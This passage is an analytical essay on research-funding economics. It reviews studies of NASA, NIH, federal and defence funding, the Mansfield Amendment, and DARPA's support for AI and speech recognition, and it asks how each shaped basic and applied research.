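Goldfarb attributes the departures to a conflict of aims. Universities reward fundamental results with reputation and salary, but most sponsors of American academic research want something they can use. These sponsors can't specify discoveries in advance or monitor a researcher closely enough to know whether she is working on their problem or her own. Goldfarb models a sponsor who wants useful results and an academic who wants standing among her peers, and examines what ends their relationship.

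Both the researcher and NASA may have a reason to end a funding relationship. A researcher whose NASA work does little for her reputation will look for money with fewer restrictions. NASA would like to keep the people who produce relevant knowledge, but Goldfarb's results suggest that it had difficulty identifying them.

With so many departures, the researchers who stayed were probably not typical of the original group. Goldfarb therefore estimated a selection model, which is a separate equation for who stays, as well as analysing how productive people were. In its usual form, such a correction has two parts:

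stays with the sponsor if *z* + *u* > 0

published output = *b* × (stays) + *x* + *e*

The variables *z* and *x* are recorded factors, such as field and past papers, while *u* and *e* cover everything the records omit. The effect of staying is *b*. Ambition, for example, might make a researcher both more likely to leave (a low *u*) and more productive (a high *e*). Staying would then look harmful in a simple comparison even if it did no harm. The correction estimates how closely *u* and *e* are related and removes the part of the gap due to that relationship. It works best when something affects who stays but does not otherwise affect how much they publish. Without such a factor, the result depends heavily on what the analyst assumes about *u* and *e*.

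Goldfarb's working paper suggests that researchers who stayed with the programme did so at the expense of their academic reputation, and that this led people to look for less restrictive funding. These results have as much to do with how restrictive the money was as with where it came from, so they also support the view that the terms of an award matter. The evidence comes from one programme in one branch of engineering, and only about 46 people stayed. *Research Policy* published the study seven years later as *The effect of government contracting on academic research* (2008).

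The researchers' departures make NASA's influence look weaker. If most could find other money within seven years, the programme's demands had a lasting effect on only a minority. Medical researchers seem to have been able to find other money. Jacob and Lefgren studied all applications for standard NIH research grants from 1980 to 2000 and found that winning one, worth roughly $1.7 million, led to only one more publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. One would expect this if scientists who are turned down for one grant get another. But aerospace engineers have fewer sponsors to choose from than biologists, and if Goldfarb is right about sponsors in general, those who left NASA's programme probably moved to sponsors who also wanted useful results.

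### Whether fewer citations mean shallower work

Goldfarb's argument depends on measuring academic reputation, and publications and citations do that reasonably well. They are less reliable for measuring how fundamental someone's research is, partly because citation habits differ so much between disciplines.

NASA's own research centres show the problem. *National Scientific Facilities and Their Science Impact on Non-Biomedical Research* (2007) compared them using an index that adjusts for how much each centre publishes:

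impact index = *h* / *N*^0.4

*N* is the number of papers, and *h* is the largest number for which *h* of those papers have at least *h* citations each. Centres tended to score higher when more of their papers were about science rather than engineering, which here included optics, robotics and computer science. Engineering papers collect fewer citations than papers in physics, chemistry or astronomy. A NASA grantee who moved from the physics of turbulent air to the design of wings would therefore probably lose citations, and her work would have become more applied. But she might also lose citations by moving from a crowded engineering subject to an obscure one, even if her new work was just as fundamental.

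A move towards applied work can raise citations. In *Asymmetric Impact of Basic Scientists during Applied Shift*, Kaku, Bito and colleagues (2025) scored 62 million papers on a scale from basic to applied. They adjusted their comparisons because basic papers generally attract fewer citations. A fall in citations is therefore poor evidence of a move in either direction unless one also knows the field.

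A grant can also lower a scientist's average citations per paper by letting her publish more. A scientist with four papers and 20 citations for each has an average of 20. If a grant pays for a fifth paper that gets five citations, her average drops to 17, even though her total citations have risen. *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026) found a pattern like this among education researchers with National Science Foundation grants. After their awards they published more in all four of the foundation's education divisions, but their average citations per paper fell, clearly in three divisions and less certainly in the fourth. Their papers did not appear in more highly cited journals either. According to the study, these results should not be taken to mean that the funded research was unimportant.

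The engineers Goldfarb studied may have done shallower work for NASA, or equally deep work that interested fewer academics. Either would have hurt their careers, but only the first would support the claim that directed money makes research less fundamental.

### What happened when federal programmes shrank

In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues (2023) came closer to measuring the character of the research itself. They had records of every research grant at 22 American universities from 2001 to 2017, including everyone each grant paid. They linked these people to patents, tax records and papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical publications.

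They then looked for sudden cuts in narrow federal programmes, such as "Cardiovascular Diseases Research". A cut counted if a programme's funding fell by at least 40% in one year, after two years without large changes, and later recovered. There were 61 such programmes, and 210 others that never had a drop of that size. Congress often causes these cuts for reasons unrelated to the science, for instance when agencies run short because legislators have reserved money for something else. About 1,300 people had received more than half their funding from a programme before it was cut, and Babina and colleagues compared them with about 16,700 who relied on the unaffected programmes. In simplified form, their equation was:

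outcome = *β* × (after the cut) + lead researcher + department in that year

The last two terms account for differences between research leaders and for anything that happened to a whole department in a given year, so *β* is the effect of the cut.

Researchers who had relied on a shrinking programme published about 15% fewer papers. The lost papers were mostly relatively basic, and were of the kind that gets more citations and appears in more prominent journals. These researchers' chance of being an inventor on a patent roughly doubled but remained small, since an average of only 0.23% of the people in the data were inventors on a new patent in any year. Later inventors made less use of the additional patents. The researchers' chance of founding a high-technology company fell by about 80% of its average.

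The evidence that the cuts caused these changes is fairly strong. The two groups had similar trends before the cuts, and the effects came from people without a recent award, who were most likely to need new money. Research staff, who don't usually decide what to study, showed no effect.

The measure of basic research is weaker. Babina and colleagues scored papers by how many clinical research terms they used, and called a paper basic if its score was below the median. This is a sensible way to separate cell biology from drug trials, but a paper on a practical laboratory device might also count as basic if it hardly mentions patients. The publication data cover only biomedicine, so the result on basic papers may not apply to physicists or computer scientists, even though the universities' grant records include them.

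### Federal money and private money

The scientists who lost this money had been doing basic research with it, even though heart disease is a practical problem. So are the concerns of the Agriculture Department, whose "Agricultural Basic and Applied Research" is another programme in the data. This doesn't prove that curiosity-driven funding supports basic research and mission-oriented funding supports applied research. If anything, the scientists' experience supports Kevles's view that a sponsor with a mission can pay for fundamental work.

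The comparison is really between federal and private funding, because companies partly replaced the money the government withdrew. After a federal cut, researchers' private funding rose by 29% in fields that received any, while their total funding fell by 14%. Companies also have practical aims, so some of these scientists exchanged one mission-oriented sponsor for another.

Babina and colleagues consider three explanations for what followed. The researchers may simply have had less money. Companies may have wanted more applied work than the government did. Or companies may have wanted to own the results, whatever kind of research produced them. Each explanation leads to a different prediction about patents and new companies.

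| Explanation | Patents after a cut | New high-technology companies after a cut |
|---|---|---|
| Less money for everything | Fewer | Fewer |
| A move from basic to applied research | More | More |
| Private sponsors take control of results | More | Fewer |
| **What happened** | **More** | **Fewer** |

Ownership of the results is the explanation that best fits the evidence. Federal grants generally leave researchers free to use their results, while companies sign detailed contracts that give them broad rights. Of the patents owned by private companies, over 40% belonged to the company that had funded the research, compared with 1.6% expected by chance. A graduate student can't easily start a company based on her invention if her sponsor owns it.

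The three explanations can all be partly true. Publications fell by about as much as total funding, so a shortage of money might explain how many papers were lost, but not why most of them were basic. Companies' preference for applied work might explain that, but *The Color of Money* (2020), an earlier version of the study, gives a reason to doubt it. Basic research receives about the same share of federal and of non-federal funding, the paper notes, and the industry contracts it examined did not meaningfully restrict scientists' ability to publish. These are averages, though, and a company that starts funding a laboratory after a sudden cut may want something different from one that has supported it for years.

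### Firms that do more science for the government

Evidence on firms suggests the opposite of Goldfarb's finding. Belenzon and Cioaca (2021), in *Guaranteed Markets and Corporate Scientific Research*, matched $5.9 trillion in US government contracts to 4,520 publicly traded American firms between 1980 and 2015. They estimate that an extra $10 million in R&D contracts led a firm to spend $4.7 million more of its own money on R&D, publish 3% more scientific papers, and employ 10% more renowned scientists. They found no effect on its patents.

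This is surprising for contracts that come with milestones and deliverables. Belenzon and Cioaca attribute it to the larger contracts that can follow the research. The firms in their data received an average of $18 million a year in research and development contracts but $93 million in contracts for the resulting products and other purchases. Agencies often gave the later contract to the firm that had done well at the research stage, without asking anyone else to bid. A firm would therefore spend its own money on science to improve its chance of winning the larger contract. In 2021 Blue Origin offered to cover up to $2 billion in costs to stay in NASA's competition for a lunar lander.

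Another version of the study, *Buyers of First Resort* (2022), reports that 78% of firms that won a research and development contract later received a product contract without competition, compared with 32% of firms that never won a research and development contract. The gap could mean that agencies like to buy everything from the same large companies. To separate cause from selection, Belenzon and Cioaca used changes in contracts that had little to do with any one firm, such as unexpected increases in an agency's budget and the shift in government priorities at the end of the Cold War, and still found that contracts increased publications.

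The additional papers also look like research that firms have little private reason to do. The effect appeared in papers that the firm's own patents did not cite or protect, and in papers that its rivals' patents cited. The laser is an example of why a government customer might make such work worthwhile. Companies built the first lasers long before they had many private customers, and in 1969 the Defense Department still accounted for 63.4% of the laser market.

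Even so, a corporate paper isn't necessarily basic research. Belenzon and Cioaca use publications to separate research from development, and they count applied work as research. They also acknowledge that firms sometimes publish technical advances and patent scientific ones. Their result shows that practical contracts moved firms from development towards research, but possibly only towards applied research.

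That would not contradict Goldfarb. An academic who takes on a practical sponsor's problem has usually been doing less practical work, while a firm starts from its products. The same NASA contract could make a professor's research more applied and a manufacturer's more scientific. Studies of firms therefore can't show that directed money is harmless to university research, and Goldfarb's study can't show that it reduces the total amount of research in the economy.

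The effect on firms has weakened. The government began to buy more commercial products and hold more open competitions, so winning the research stage gave a firm less of an advantage at the next stage. Competitive contracts rose from 36% of all contract spending in 1980 to 68% in 2015. Over roughly the same period, the number of corporate publications per $1 million in research contracts fell from a high of eight in 1983 to fewer than two. Many other things changed in those years, so the two trends are only suggestive. Knott and colleagues found that the effect of federal contracts on firms' research and development productivity grew with how long a firm had worked for the government, but not with the scale of that work. This is consistent with firms responding to a lasting relationship with a customer.

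### The few patents that matter most

Research funded by a sponsor with practical aims might also lead only to narrow inventions that nobody else can use. Corredoira, Goldfarb and Shi (2017), in *Federal Funding and the Rate and Direction of Inventive Activity*, tested this on 4,311 patents from federally funded research, granted between 2001 and 2004. They matched each with corporate patents from the same narrow technical class and about the same date.

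Inventors need to cite only their immediate predecessors, so counting the later patents that cite an invention would capture only the first step in its history. Corredoira and colleagues therefore followed the chain of citations for about ten years. If two later patents cite an invention, and ten different patents cite each of those two, an ordinary count gives the invention two citations, but its family tree has 22 members. Their measure, influence, rises with the size of the tree and the number of connections inside it. Many connections suggest that later inventors had few ways to avoid using the original idea.

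The typical federally funded patent was no more influential than its corporate match. But among the most influential patents, the federal ones had about 51% more influence. The difference came mainly from research that the Defense Department, the Department of Health and Human Services and the National Science Foundation sponsored at universities and other non-profits. Patents from the government's own laboratories tended to be less influential. Federal money also went more often to technical areas that companies had neglected, and didn't appear to drive companies out of them afterwards.

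The Defense Department and the civilian National Science Foundation both did well when they paid universities, which suggests that the institution doing the research mattered at least as much as the sponsor's purpose. The agencies may also have been good at finding the best university groups, and matching patents by class and date would not reveal that.

An influential invention need not come from fundamental research. Corredoira and colleagues restrict their claims to Pasteur's and Edison's cells of Stokes's table, because research with no practical use in mind rarely leads to a patent. They cite an earlier finding that only about one in ten NIH grants leads directly to a patent, while almost one in three produces a paper that a patent later cites. Their data could therefore show a sponsor getting better inventions even if its grantees had given up pure basic research, because that research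 would hardly appear in the data.

### A measure for all of science

Kaku and colleagues tried to measure the balance directly. They asked a large language model to rate about 45,000 abstracts from 0 for the most basic to 1 for the most applied. They trained a second, simpler model to predict these ratings from a numerical representation of the text, and used it to score all 62 million papers, which date from 1970 to 2023. Ten versions with different instructions, models and definitions ranked papers in nearly the same order, and they chose the one that agreed best with expert ratings.

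Most papers that led to a Nobel Prize score near the basic end of the scale, where lower scores mean more basic research. A 1982 paper on how electrons behave in two dimensions in a strong magnetic field scored 0.001. Kary Mullis's 1985 paper on the polymerase chain reaction, the standard method for copying DNA, was more applied and scored 0.640.

Scientists' work tends to become more applied over their careers, and new entrants to science are also moving towards applied research. Kaku and colleagues, who call this an applied shift, suggest that funders and evaluators who want practical benefits may be partly responsible, but they don't test this by comparing scientists before and after an award. They do score papers by how basic or applied they are, and the scores for the papers of four American agencies, including the Defense Department and NASA, are in line with each agency's stated balance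 between the two. This helps to show that the score works, but it would also be true if each agency had merely picked scientists who already did the kind of work it wanted. Employers may also contribute to the shift, since 42% of new PhDs enter the private sector, almost as many as the 43% who enter academia, according to figures that Kaku and colleagues cite.

The score also places all research on a single line from basic to applied, which is the fault Stokes found in Bush. Some of the shift could therefore be towards work in Pasteur's cell, which seeks both fundamental understanding and practical use. Some could also come from researchers describing the same kind of work differently, since the score depends on the wording of abstracts.

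Kaku and colleagues' findings about teams suggest what might be lost if the shift is real. They classified scientists by their first ten papers and called the most basic fifth "basic scientists". They then compared papers that were similar in subject, team size, past record and other respects. Papers with a basic scientist on the team were 38% more likely to be among the 1% most cited in their field, whereas having an applied scientist made little difference. Applied research was also cited more when the team included a basic scientist. The effect was negative in business, economics and the social sciences, and successful teams in other fields may simply find it easier to recruit basic scientists. But if the result is even partly causal, a sponsor who draws young scientists straight into applied work may eventually get worse applied research.

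Of the studies in the table below, only those by Babina and colleagues and by Kaku and colleagues measured how basic the papers were.

| Study | Sponsor | Comparison | Outcome | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfarb | NASA's aerospace engineering programme | University researchers who stayed and those who left, 1981–1988 | Publications and citations | Staying lowered academic standing |
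| *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* | National Science Foundation, education research | Change in scholars' output after an award | Publications and average citations | More papers, generally with fewer citations each |
| Babina and colleagues | Federal programmes, partly replaced by companies | Researchers in programmes with and without sudden cuts | Number and type of biomedical papers | Cuts reduced papers, especially basic ones |
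| Belenzon and Cioaca | US government agencies | Changes in firms' research and development contracts | Corporate papers and patents | More papers, no change in patents |
| Corredoira and colleagues | US government agencies | Federally funded patents and matched corporate ones | Influence on later patents | Higher among the top patents, no difference at the median |
| Kaku and colleagues | Many | Papers and careers over time, 1970–2023 | Position between basic and applied | More applied, with the role of funding untested |

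## What happened when the US military withdrew from university research

American universities lost most of their military funding in the early 1970s and never fully regained it, whereas the federal programmes that Babina and colleagues studied later recovered from their cuts. *Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) follows the universities, fields and young scientists that had depended on this military money. Its results bear on whether anyone else would have paid for the same science, a question on which Forman and Kevles disagree.

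### Protest, Project Hindsight and Congress

During the Vietnam War, students and scientists began to challenge military research at conferences and on campuses, and confronted academics who advised the Pentagon. Science for the People, which grew out of an organization of these critics, said in 1981 that universities had for a time moved some military work elsewhere or made its purpose more obvious.

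The Pentagon had its own doubts about basic research. In Project Hindsight, a study it ran in the mid-1960s, teams of scientists and engineers traced the research behind about twenty weapon systems. They identified roughly 700 contributions and classed 9% as science and the rest as technology. Only about two contributions, or 0.3%, came from undirected science, which had no practical goal.

This figure depends heavily on how far back the teams looked. They concentrated on work done since 1945, so Einstein's 1917 physics would not have counted towards a weapon that used a laser. They also looked for distinct contributions to particular systems, which tends to miss what the engineers had learned as students.

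In 1968 the House Appropriations Committee also complained that the Defense Department was paying for studies "on a myriad of topics", some of which had little apparent military use. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), found similar problems at the Air Force Office of Scientific Research. The office supported about 1,200 projects at 391 institutions and had renewed three quarters of them at least once. According to GAO's *Need to Strengthen Management Control over the Basic Research Program*, federal policy since 1954 had been that agencies other than the National Science Foundation should support basic research in areas close to their missions. The Air Force office interpreted this policy loosely and did not record its reasons for choosing projects. One researcher had agreed to spend half his time on a project but gave it only two months at the outset.

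The auditors considered this bad management, although light supervision was one reason scientists liked military sponsors. They also argued that spending on unrelated science left less money for research the Air Force needed. The Bowman committee had worried instead that applied research would displace basic research.

### The Mansfield Amendment

In November 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, named after Senator Mike Mansfield, as part of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 1970. It barred the Department of Defense from spending that year's funds on any research project without a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation."

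Officials then had to decide what this meant. GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* (1970), a report that Mansfield requested, found that the department had given the armed services no common criteria. One official thought it shouldn't set any, because the decision was a matter of individual judgement. Reviewers disagreed with each other. Army headquarters reinstated 14 of 28 projects that its field offices had rejected. In the Navy, the first reviewers rejected five of 200 general physics projects and the final reviewers rejected 47.

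The services eventually disqualified 434 of about 6,600 basic research projects, or 7%. Reviewers usually rejected a project because a civilian agency was responsible for the subject, or because the work was too far from any application. The Navy ended 14 years of support for research on preventing tooth decay because most of its personnel did not serve for long. The Army dropped a project in mathematical theory that it had funded for 15 years. The Air Force gave up 26 nuclear physics projects, costing $12 million, which it considered more suitable for the AEC and NASA. The Navy also decided to stop funding elementary particle physics, one of Kevles's main examples of defence-funded fundamental science. The Advanced Research Projects Agency, which paid for much early AI research, disqualified no projects.

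Congress soon softened the test, requiring only "a potential relationship" to a military function, as judged by the Secretary of Defense. In 1979 President Carter and his defence secretary, Harold Brown, interpreted this broadly enough to cover basic research in general. George Gamota, the Pentagon research director, said the following year that nothing in the law prevented his department from supporting basic research. Science for the People, which had wanted a strict limit, complained that officials now ignored the limit.

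The amendment's direct effect on spending was small. Of the disqualified projects, 220 accounted for $8.8 million of fiscal 1970 funds, about 2% of the department's research budget. That figure somewhat understates the loss, because the services paid for research in instalments and would probably have renewed many of the projects. Even so, the loss was far smaller than the eventual fall in university funding. Military spending on basic research had already peaked in 1965–66, before the amendment, and Glantz and Albers concluded that the amendment did not significantly change the department's research at Stanford. If the amendment had a large effect, it was probably through proposals that officials later decided not to fund, which GAO's count of disqualified projects could not include.

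### The Pentagon's own account of the damage

By 1976 the Pentagon wanted to win university scientists back. *Fundamental Research in Universities* (1976), a study by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, traced the problem to academic opposition to the Vietnam War, made worse by the amendment and the later emphasis on "relevance". The board thought military research had shifted from fundamental, long-range science towards applied work with quicker results. It also worried that the Pentagon was not finding enough good scientists, particularly young ones, to advise it.

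According to the board, the department responded to the amendment by declaring all the research it supported relevant, and managers were then supposed to justify that claim for each project on a standard form. They often tied a project to a particular weapon, or exaggerated so much that scientists preferred to write their own justifications. A scientist doing fundamental research on a question she had chosen herself could then face criticism from students and colleagues, because her work was by definition military. In the board's view, managers applied the relevance test so zealously that short-term applied work came to dominate the department's programmes.

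This is good evidence that the terms of an award matter, since the sponsor and its mission had stayed the same. But the budget was also shrinking, and a department short of money may protect its most urgent projects under any rules. The board was also an advocate, and Gamota, its executive secretary for the study, later led the Pentagon's effort to rebuild its ties with universities. When the board asked the Army, Navy and Air Force about those ties, all three said there were no problems.

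The board recommended that scientists no longer have to show the relevance of their own projects. Managers would instead defend whole fields of research to Congress. The board also proposed up to $100 million a year in new funding, which would roughly double the department's spending on fundamental research at universities. Some of this money could pay about 20 selected scientists $200,000–250,000 a year for five years, and some could go to younger academics without tenure.

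The board also noticed that universities were more exposed to cuts than the Pentagon's own laboratories. When Congress approved less than the department had requested, the department took most of the difference from outside research. Suppose a sponsor spends $30 million in its own laboratories and $70 million outside them. If its total budget falls by half and it protects its laboratories completely, outside spending drops to $20 million, a fall of 71%. This may help to explain why universities lost around two-thirds of their defence funding when, according to Science for the People, the department's basic research as a whole lost nearly half.

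The Pentagon's support for basic research at universities grew by almost 70% in the three years after 1976. If funding had fallen to a third of its peak, this growth would have restored it to only about 57% of the peak, or less if part of the increase was inflation.

### How Gross and colleagues measured the loss

Gross and colleagues report that defence funding for university research fell by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s. In their introduction, quoted in Good Science Project's *Moonshots, the Impact of Science Cuts, the Genesis Mission, and more*, they say it fell by nearly 70% in real dollars from its peak in the late 1960s. They combined about a dozen sources, mostly covering 1960 to 1990, including defence and National Science Foundation awards, university accounts, and records of scientists, doctorates, papers and patents.

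The most useful source was a national register of scientists that the National Science Foundation kept. Its 1970 edition allowed Gross and colleagues to identify which university scientists had defence funding just before most of the cuts. They could then work out how much each university and field depended on the department, and compare the more dependent with the less dependent before and after 1970. In its usual form, such a comparison estimates:

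outcome = *β* × (dependence in 1970) × (after 1970) + university's usual level + changes common to that year

Suppose one university drew 40% of its research money from the department and later published 12% fewer papers, while another drew 10% and published 3% fewer. The first was 30 points more dependent on the department and its decline was nine points larger, so each ten points of dependence would have reduced the number of papers by about 3%. Gross and colleagues made similar comparisons for individuals, countries and technologies, and in each case those that had relied on defence money did worse in the long run.

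| What they compared | Result after 1970 |
|---|---|
| Universities and fields with more or less defence support | Publications and doctoral training declined where support had been greater |
| Early-career scientists with and without defence funding | Those with it were more likely to leave universities, many for industry, and some became more likely to patent |
| American output and that of other countries in fields the department had supported | The American lead shrank |
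| Technology areas with more or less exposure to the cuts | Innovation that drew on science declined in the more exposed areas |
| Defence patents that drew on science, in the most exposed areas | They rose at first, then declined over the long run |

Fewer people with new doctorates also went to work in the defence industry.

An official who judged the withdrawal by its early effect on defence patents might have thought it successful and would have missed the later decline. Project Hindsight's twenty-year window had a similar weakness. One possible explanation for the early patent results and later decline is that scientists who moved to companies could turn recent university research into inventions, including military ones. Meanwhile, universities were producing fewer doctorates and less research for the next generation of inventors to use. Gross and colleagues' findings fit this explanation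 but do not prove it.

Babina and colleagues also found that scientists became more likely to patent after losing federal money. However, they followed individual researchers, so they could not have detected a decline across a whole area of technology. The 1970s results suggest that overall innovation can fall even when displaced scientists patent more.

### How far the cuts explain the decline

In Columbia Magazine, the historian Alma Steingart describes other problems American science had in the 1970s: legislators wanted more useful research, a weak economy reduced science funding, and there was a feeling that universities were producing more PhDs than the economy could absorb. The comparison removes these influences if they affected every university and field equally, but they may not have. Defence money had helped physics and engineering expand quickly, so a general surplus of PhDs could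 have hurt those fields most even if the military had kept paying.

Selection may also explain some of the results for young scientists. The Defense Department may have preferred people interested in practical devices, who would have been more likely to join a company anyway. For established scientists, an analyst could check whether the funded and unfunded groups were following similar trends before 1970, but new PhDs have almost no earlier career to compare. Selection is less likely to be the whole explanation because the results for individuals, universities and countries agree, and selection would have to work differently in each.

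Scientists who lost military grants also competed for the remaining money. If a physicist at a dependent university won a National Science Foundation grant that would otherwise have gone to a less dependent one, the cuts hurt both universities, and the difference between them would understate the damage. If students went to the less dependent university instead, the difference would overstate the national loss. The comparison with other countries avoids both problems, because moves between American universities don't change the American total. However, other countries might have been catching up in physics and engineering even without the cuts.

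Despite these reservations, the results are strong evidence that other funders did not fully replace the defence money. The government had tried to replace some of it. According to GAO, the National Science Foundation's 1971 budget request included an increase to help it take over good projects that the Pentagon and other agencies had dropped. But taking over projects worth $8.8 million a year was a much smaller task than replacing two-thirds of the military's university research, and federal research support in general was beginning to fall in real terms.

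Some fields had few alternatives to military funding. A 1995 committee cited by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that the Defense Department had historically provided most federal funding for academic electrical engineering, metallurgy and materials, and computer science. The NIH had money on a similar scale, but for the life sciences. If Myers is right about how hard it is for biologists to move even a modest distance between biomedical topics, few physicists could have followed the money into biology.

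### What Forman and Kevles could each make of it

The result fits Kevles's position fairly well. The research and training that defence agencies had been funding shrank when they left, so at least in the 1970s, losing military money often meant less science. Civilian sponsors did not make up enough of the loss, which is a difficulty for the view that the military had merely crowded out a willing civilian sponsor.

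These findings are consistent with Forman's argument that the armed forces decided which parts of physics would grow, since one would expect those parts to shrink when the armed forces lost interest. The drop in the number of PhDs entering the defence industry also fits his claim that American society was using physicists more than they were using it. Universities had been supplying the military with trained people as well as research, even when that research was open and not aimed at a particular weapon.

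The cuts of the 1970s show how much universities had come to depend on the Defense Department, but not how physics would have developed without military money. In 1945 the government could still have funded university science through the civilian agency that Vannevar Bush wanted. By 1970 universities had spent 25 years hiring people and buying equipment with military money, and losing it suddenly could do great damage even if the original growth had been badly directed.

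The results also provide little evidence about the balance between basic and applied research, because counts of papers and doctorates include both kinds, and patents that draw on science may draw on either. Forman's claim would be easier to test on the scientists who lost defence funding in 1970 but stayed at universities with other support. If military money had been keeping them from fundamental questions, their later papers should have become more fundamental than those of colleagues who had never had military funding.

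## Artificial intelligence research under US defence funding

The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) kept paying for artificial intelligence (AI) research while other parts of the Pentagon withdrew from universities. AI researchers try to make computers do things that require intelligence in people, such as understanding speech or making plans. The agency, renamed DARPA in 1972, always wanted this work for its eventual military use but changed the conditions on its money several times. Its funding of AI is therefore a rough test of whether such conditions matter when the sponsor and its mission stay the same.

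### Few laboratories and few conditions

Private and military money both helped start the field. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which researchers from Bell Laboratories and IBM helped organize. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the Air Force paid for almost all the work on the Logic Theorist, a theorem-proving program that many people consider the first successful piece of AI. At MIT, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky began their AI project in 1957 on a spoken agreement with Jerome Wiesner, who then ran a military-funded electronics laboratory. Wiesner gave them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine, and in return they agreed to help supervise the laboratory's mathematics students.

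ARPA opened an office for computing research in 1962 and soon turned small AI projects into large ones. J.C.R. Licklider, who ran the office, argued that AI was central to ARPA's mission because advanced command-and-control systems would need it. He interpreted this broadly enough to fund research on problem solving, language, pattern recognition and automatic theorem proving. Project MAC, a computing project at MIT, spent roughly a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. For the first ten to fifteen years, McCarthy, Minsky and others could regard their research as having essentially no immediate applications.

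Even a project with an obvious military purpose could require basic research. In 1966 the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) set up an AI centre to develop machines that could gather information in hostile environments. To build a robot called Shakey, its researchers had to study how a machine could plan, see and understand language. Their planning method remained in use after the robot itself was not. Stokes placed this kind of work, basic research inspired by a practical use, in Pasteur's quadrant.

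However, ARPA gave most of its AI funding to MIT, Stanford, SRI and what is now Carnegie Mellon University, and smaller amounts to a second tier of universities. Researchers at the favoured laboratories had great freedom, but someone elsewhere with a different idea of AI might have had trouble finding any money.

### Relevance without large cuts

In 1969 Lawrence Roberts became director of the computing office. He turned AI into a formal programme with its own line in the budget, so he had to justify it to the Defense Department, the administration and Congress. The leading universities kept most of their funding, but the office now asked them for interim reports and more tangible results. Researchers began to feel constrained, and the National Research Council thought they were partly right.

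The Mansfield Amendment added to the pressure in the same year, so its effect is hard to separate from that of Roberts's own preference for order. ARPA disqualified no projects under the amendment, but according to the National Research Council, Roberts and his successors now had to justify AI research by its immediate usefulness to the military.

Scientific criticism also gave the agency a reason to be stricter. In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill, who had no expertise in AI, wrote a sceptical review of the field and was especially harsh about robotics. The Defense Department set up its own panel, which included leading AI researchers and raised some of the same questions. DARPA then moved money out of robotics, which hurt SRI. However, the AI researcher Saul Amarel denied that Lighthill's report had any effect in the United States.

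### A target for understanding speech

The Speech Understanding Research programme, which Roberts started in 1971, had a much more specific goal. He wanted a computer that could understand any speaker using a vocabulary of 10,000 words. A National Academy of Sciences committee had advised against the project, and its chairman, John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, thought the task impossible. Roberts's own advisers proposed an easier target of 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken by a limited number of people in a quiet room. He committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to fund five more.

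Several groups competed, and Carnegie Mellon's Harpy system came closest to the target. Raj Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* compares its performance with the original specification. Reddy had helped build Harpy, so he was not a neutral judge.

| | Target set in 1971 | Harpy in 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Errors of meaning | Under 10% | 5% |
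| Computing required | About 300 million instructions per second of speech | About a tenth of that |

*Speech understanding systems* (1977), the summary report of the programme's steering committee, reports that Harpy correctly recognised 91% of sentences from five speakers. This is compatible with Reddy's 5% error rate, because a computer can get a word wrong and still interpret the speaker's request correctly.

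Harpy drew on two earlier systems at Carnegie Mellon. Hearsay-I combined separate modules for sound, grammar and meaning, which proposed and tested guesses about a sentence. James Baker's Dragon instead put all this knowledge into a single network, in which each path was one way of pronouncing an acceptable sentence. Dragon used what mathematicians call a hidden Markov model. In simplified form, it chose the path with the highest score:

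score = product, over all steps, of P(next state given current state) × P(sound given state)

A state is a position in the network, such as a particular sound within a word. Dragon was slow because it compared all the paths. Harpy kept the network but dropped the first of the two probabilities, and at each step it discarded every path that scored well below the best one. If only 200 of 10,000 states remained, for example, the program could ignore the other 98%. This could discard the right answer, but in practice it seldom did much harm.

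Baker's approach differed from most AI research at Carnegie Mellon because it contained no explicit rules of English. Two mathematicians at the Institute for Defense Analyses had helped develop the theory behind it. Reddy's group could try such different methods partly because it built several systems that it planned to discard. A demanding target can therefore leave room for exploration, at least if researchers have five years and are free to choose their methods.

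### Why the speech money stopped

DARPA ended the programme without funding the second five years. The agency had specified how accurate the system should be but had not settled all the details of the test, and researchers and DARPA managers disagreed about whether Harpy had passed. Licklider later said that the project had met its main objectives but had not produced an impressive enough device.

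Reddy's results suggest why the rules of the test mattered so much. Hearsay-II, a later system from his laboratory, misunderstood about 16% of sentences in a test with simple grammar, and 26% with more complex grammar and the same vocabulary. The difficulty of a 1,000-word target could therefore vary a lot. Harpy also needed to be tuned to each speaker. Its error rate on strings of digits rose from 2% to 7% with 20 speakers and no individual tuning. Roberts had wanted a machine that understood anyone, so meeting his advisers' easier target didn't necessarily give DARPA what it wanted.

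The research proved useful much later. Baker and his wife, Janet, who had also worked on speech at Carnegie Mellon, founded Dragon Systems in 1982 and received DARPA contracts from 1986. In 1997 the company released a program that could take dictation at normal speaking speed with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. IBM had also continued to study speech and made important advances, which makes it harder to say how much DARPA's programme contributed, especially as the Bakers had worked at IBM for several years.

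### Strategic Computing

DARPA returned to speech research on a large scale in 1984 as part of Strategic Computing, a programme on which it had planned to spend $1 billion over ten years. It promised the Air Force an assistant for pilots, the Army a self-driving land vehicle and the Navy a system to help manage air battles. About 60% of the money went to industry. DARPA also wanted to train more graduate students. The promised machines required fundamental advances that nobody could schedule.

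The National Research Council reports federal spending on AI with and without Strategic Computing. In the table, the programme's budget is the difference between these two figures, and the shares are calculated from the amounts.

| Federal AI research funding | 1984 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | $44.1 million | $86.0 million |
| Applied research outside Strategic Computing | $12.5 million | $73.0 million |
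| Strategic Computing | $49.0 million | $115.0 million |
| Total | $105.6 million | $274.0 million |
| Basic research as a share of the total | 42% | 31% |

Basic research's share fell, but its funding almost doubled, so these figures don't show that Strategic Computing took money from it. The programme also wasn't solely responsible for the shift, because applied research elsewhere in the government grew even faster. The division between basic and applied research is also somewhat arbitrary, since the government budgeted all of Strategic Computing as applied research, including any fundamental work its researchers did.

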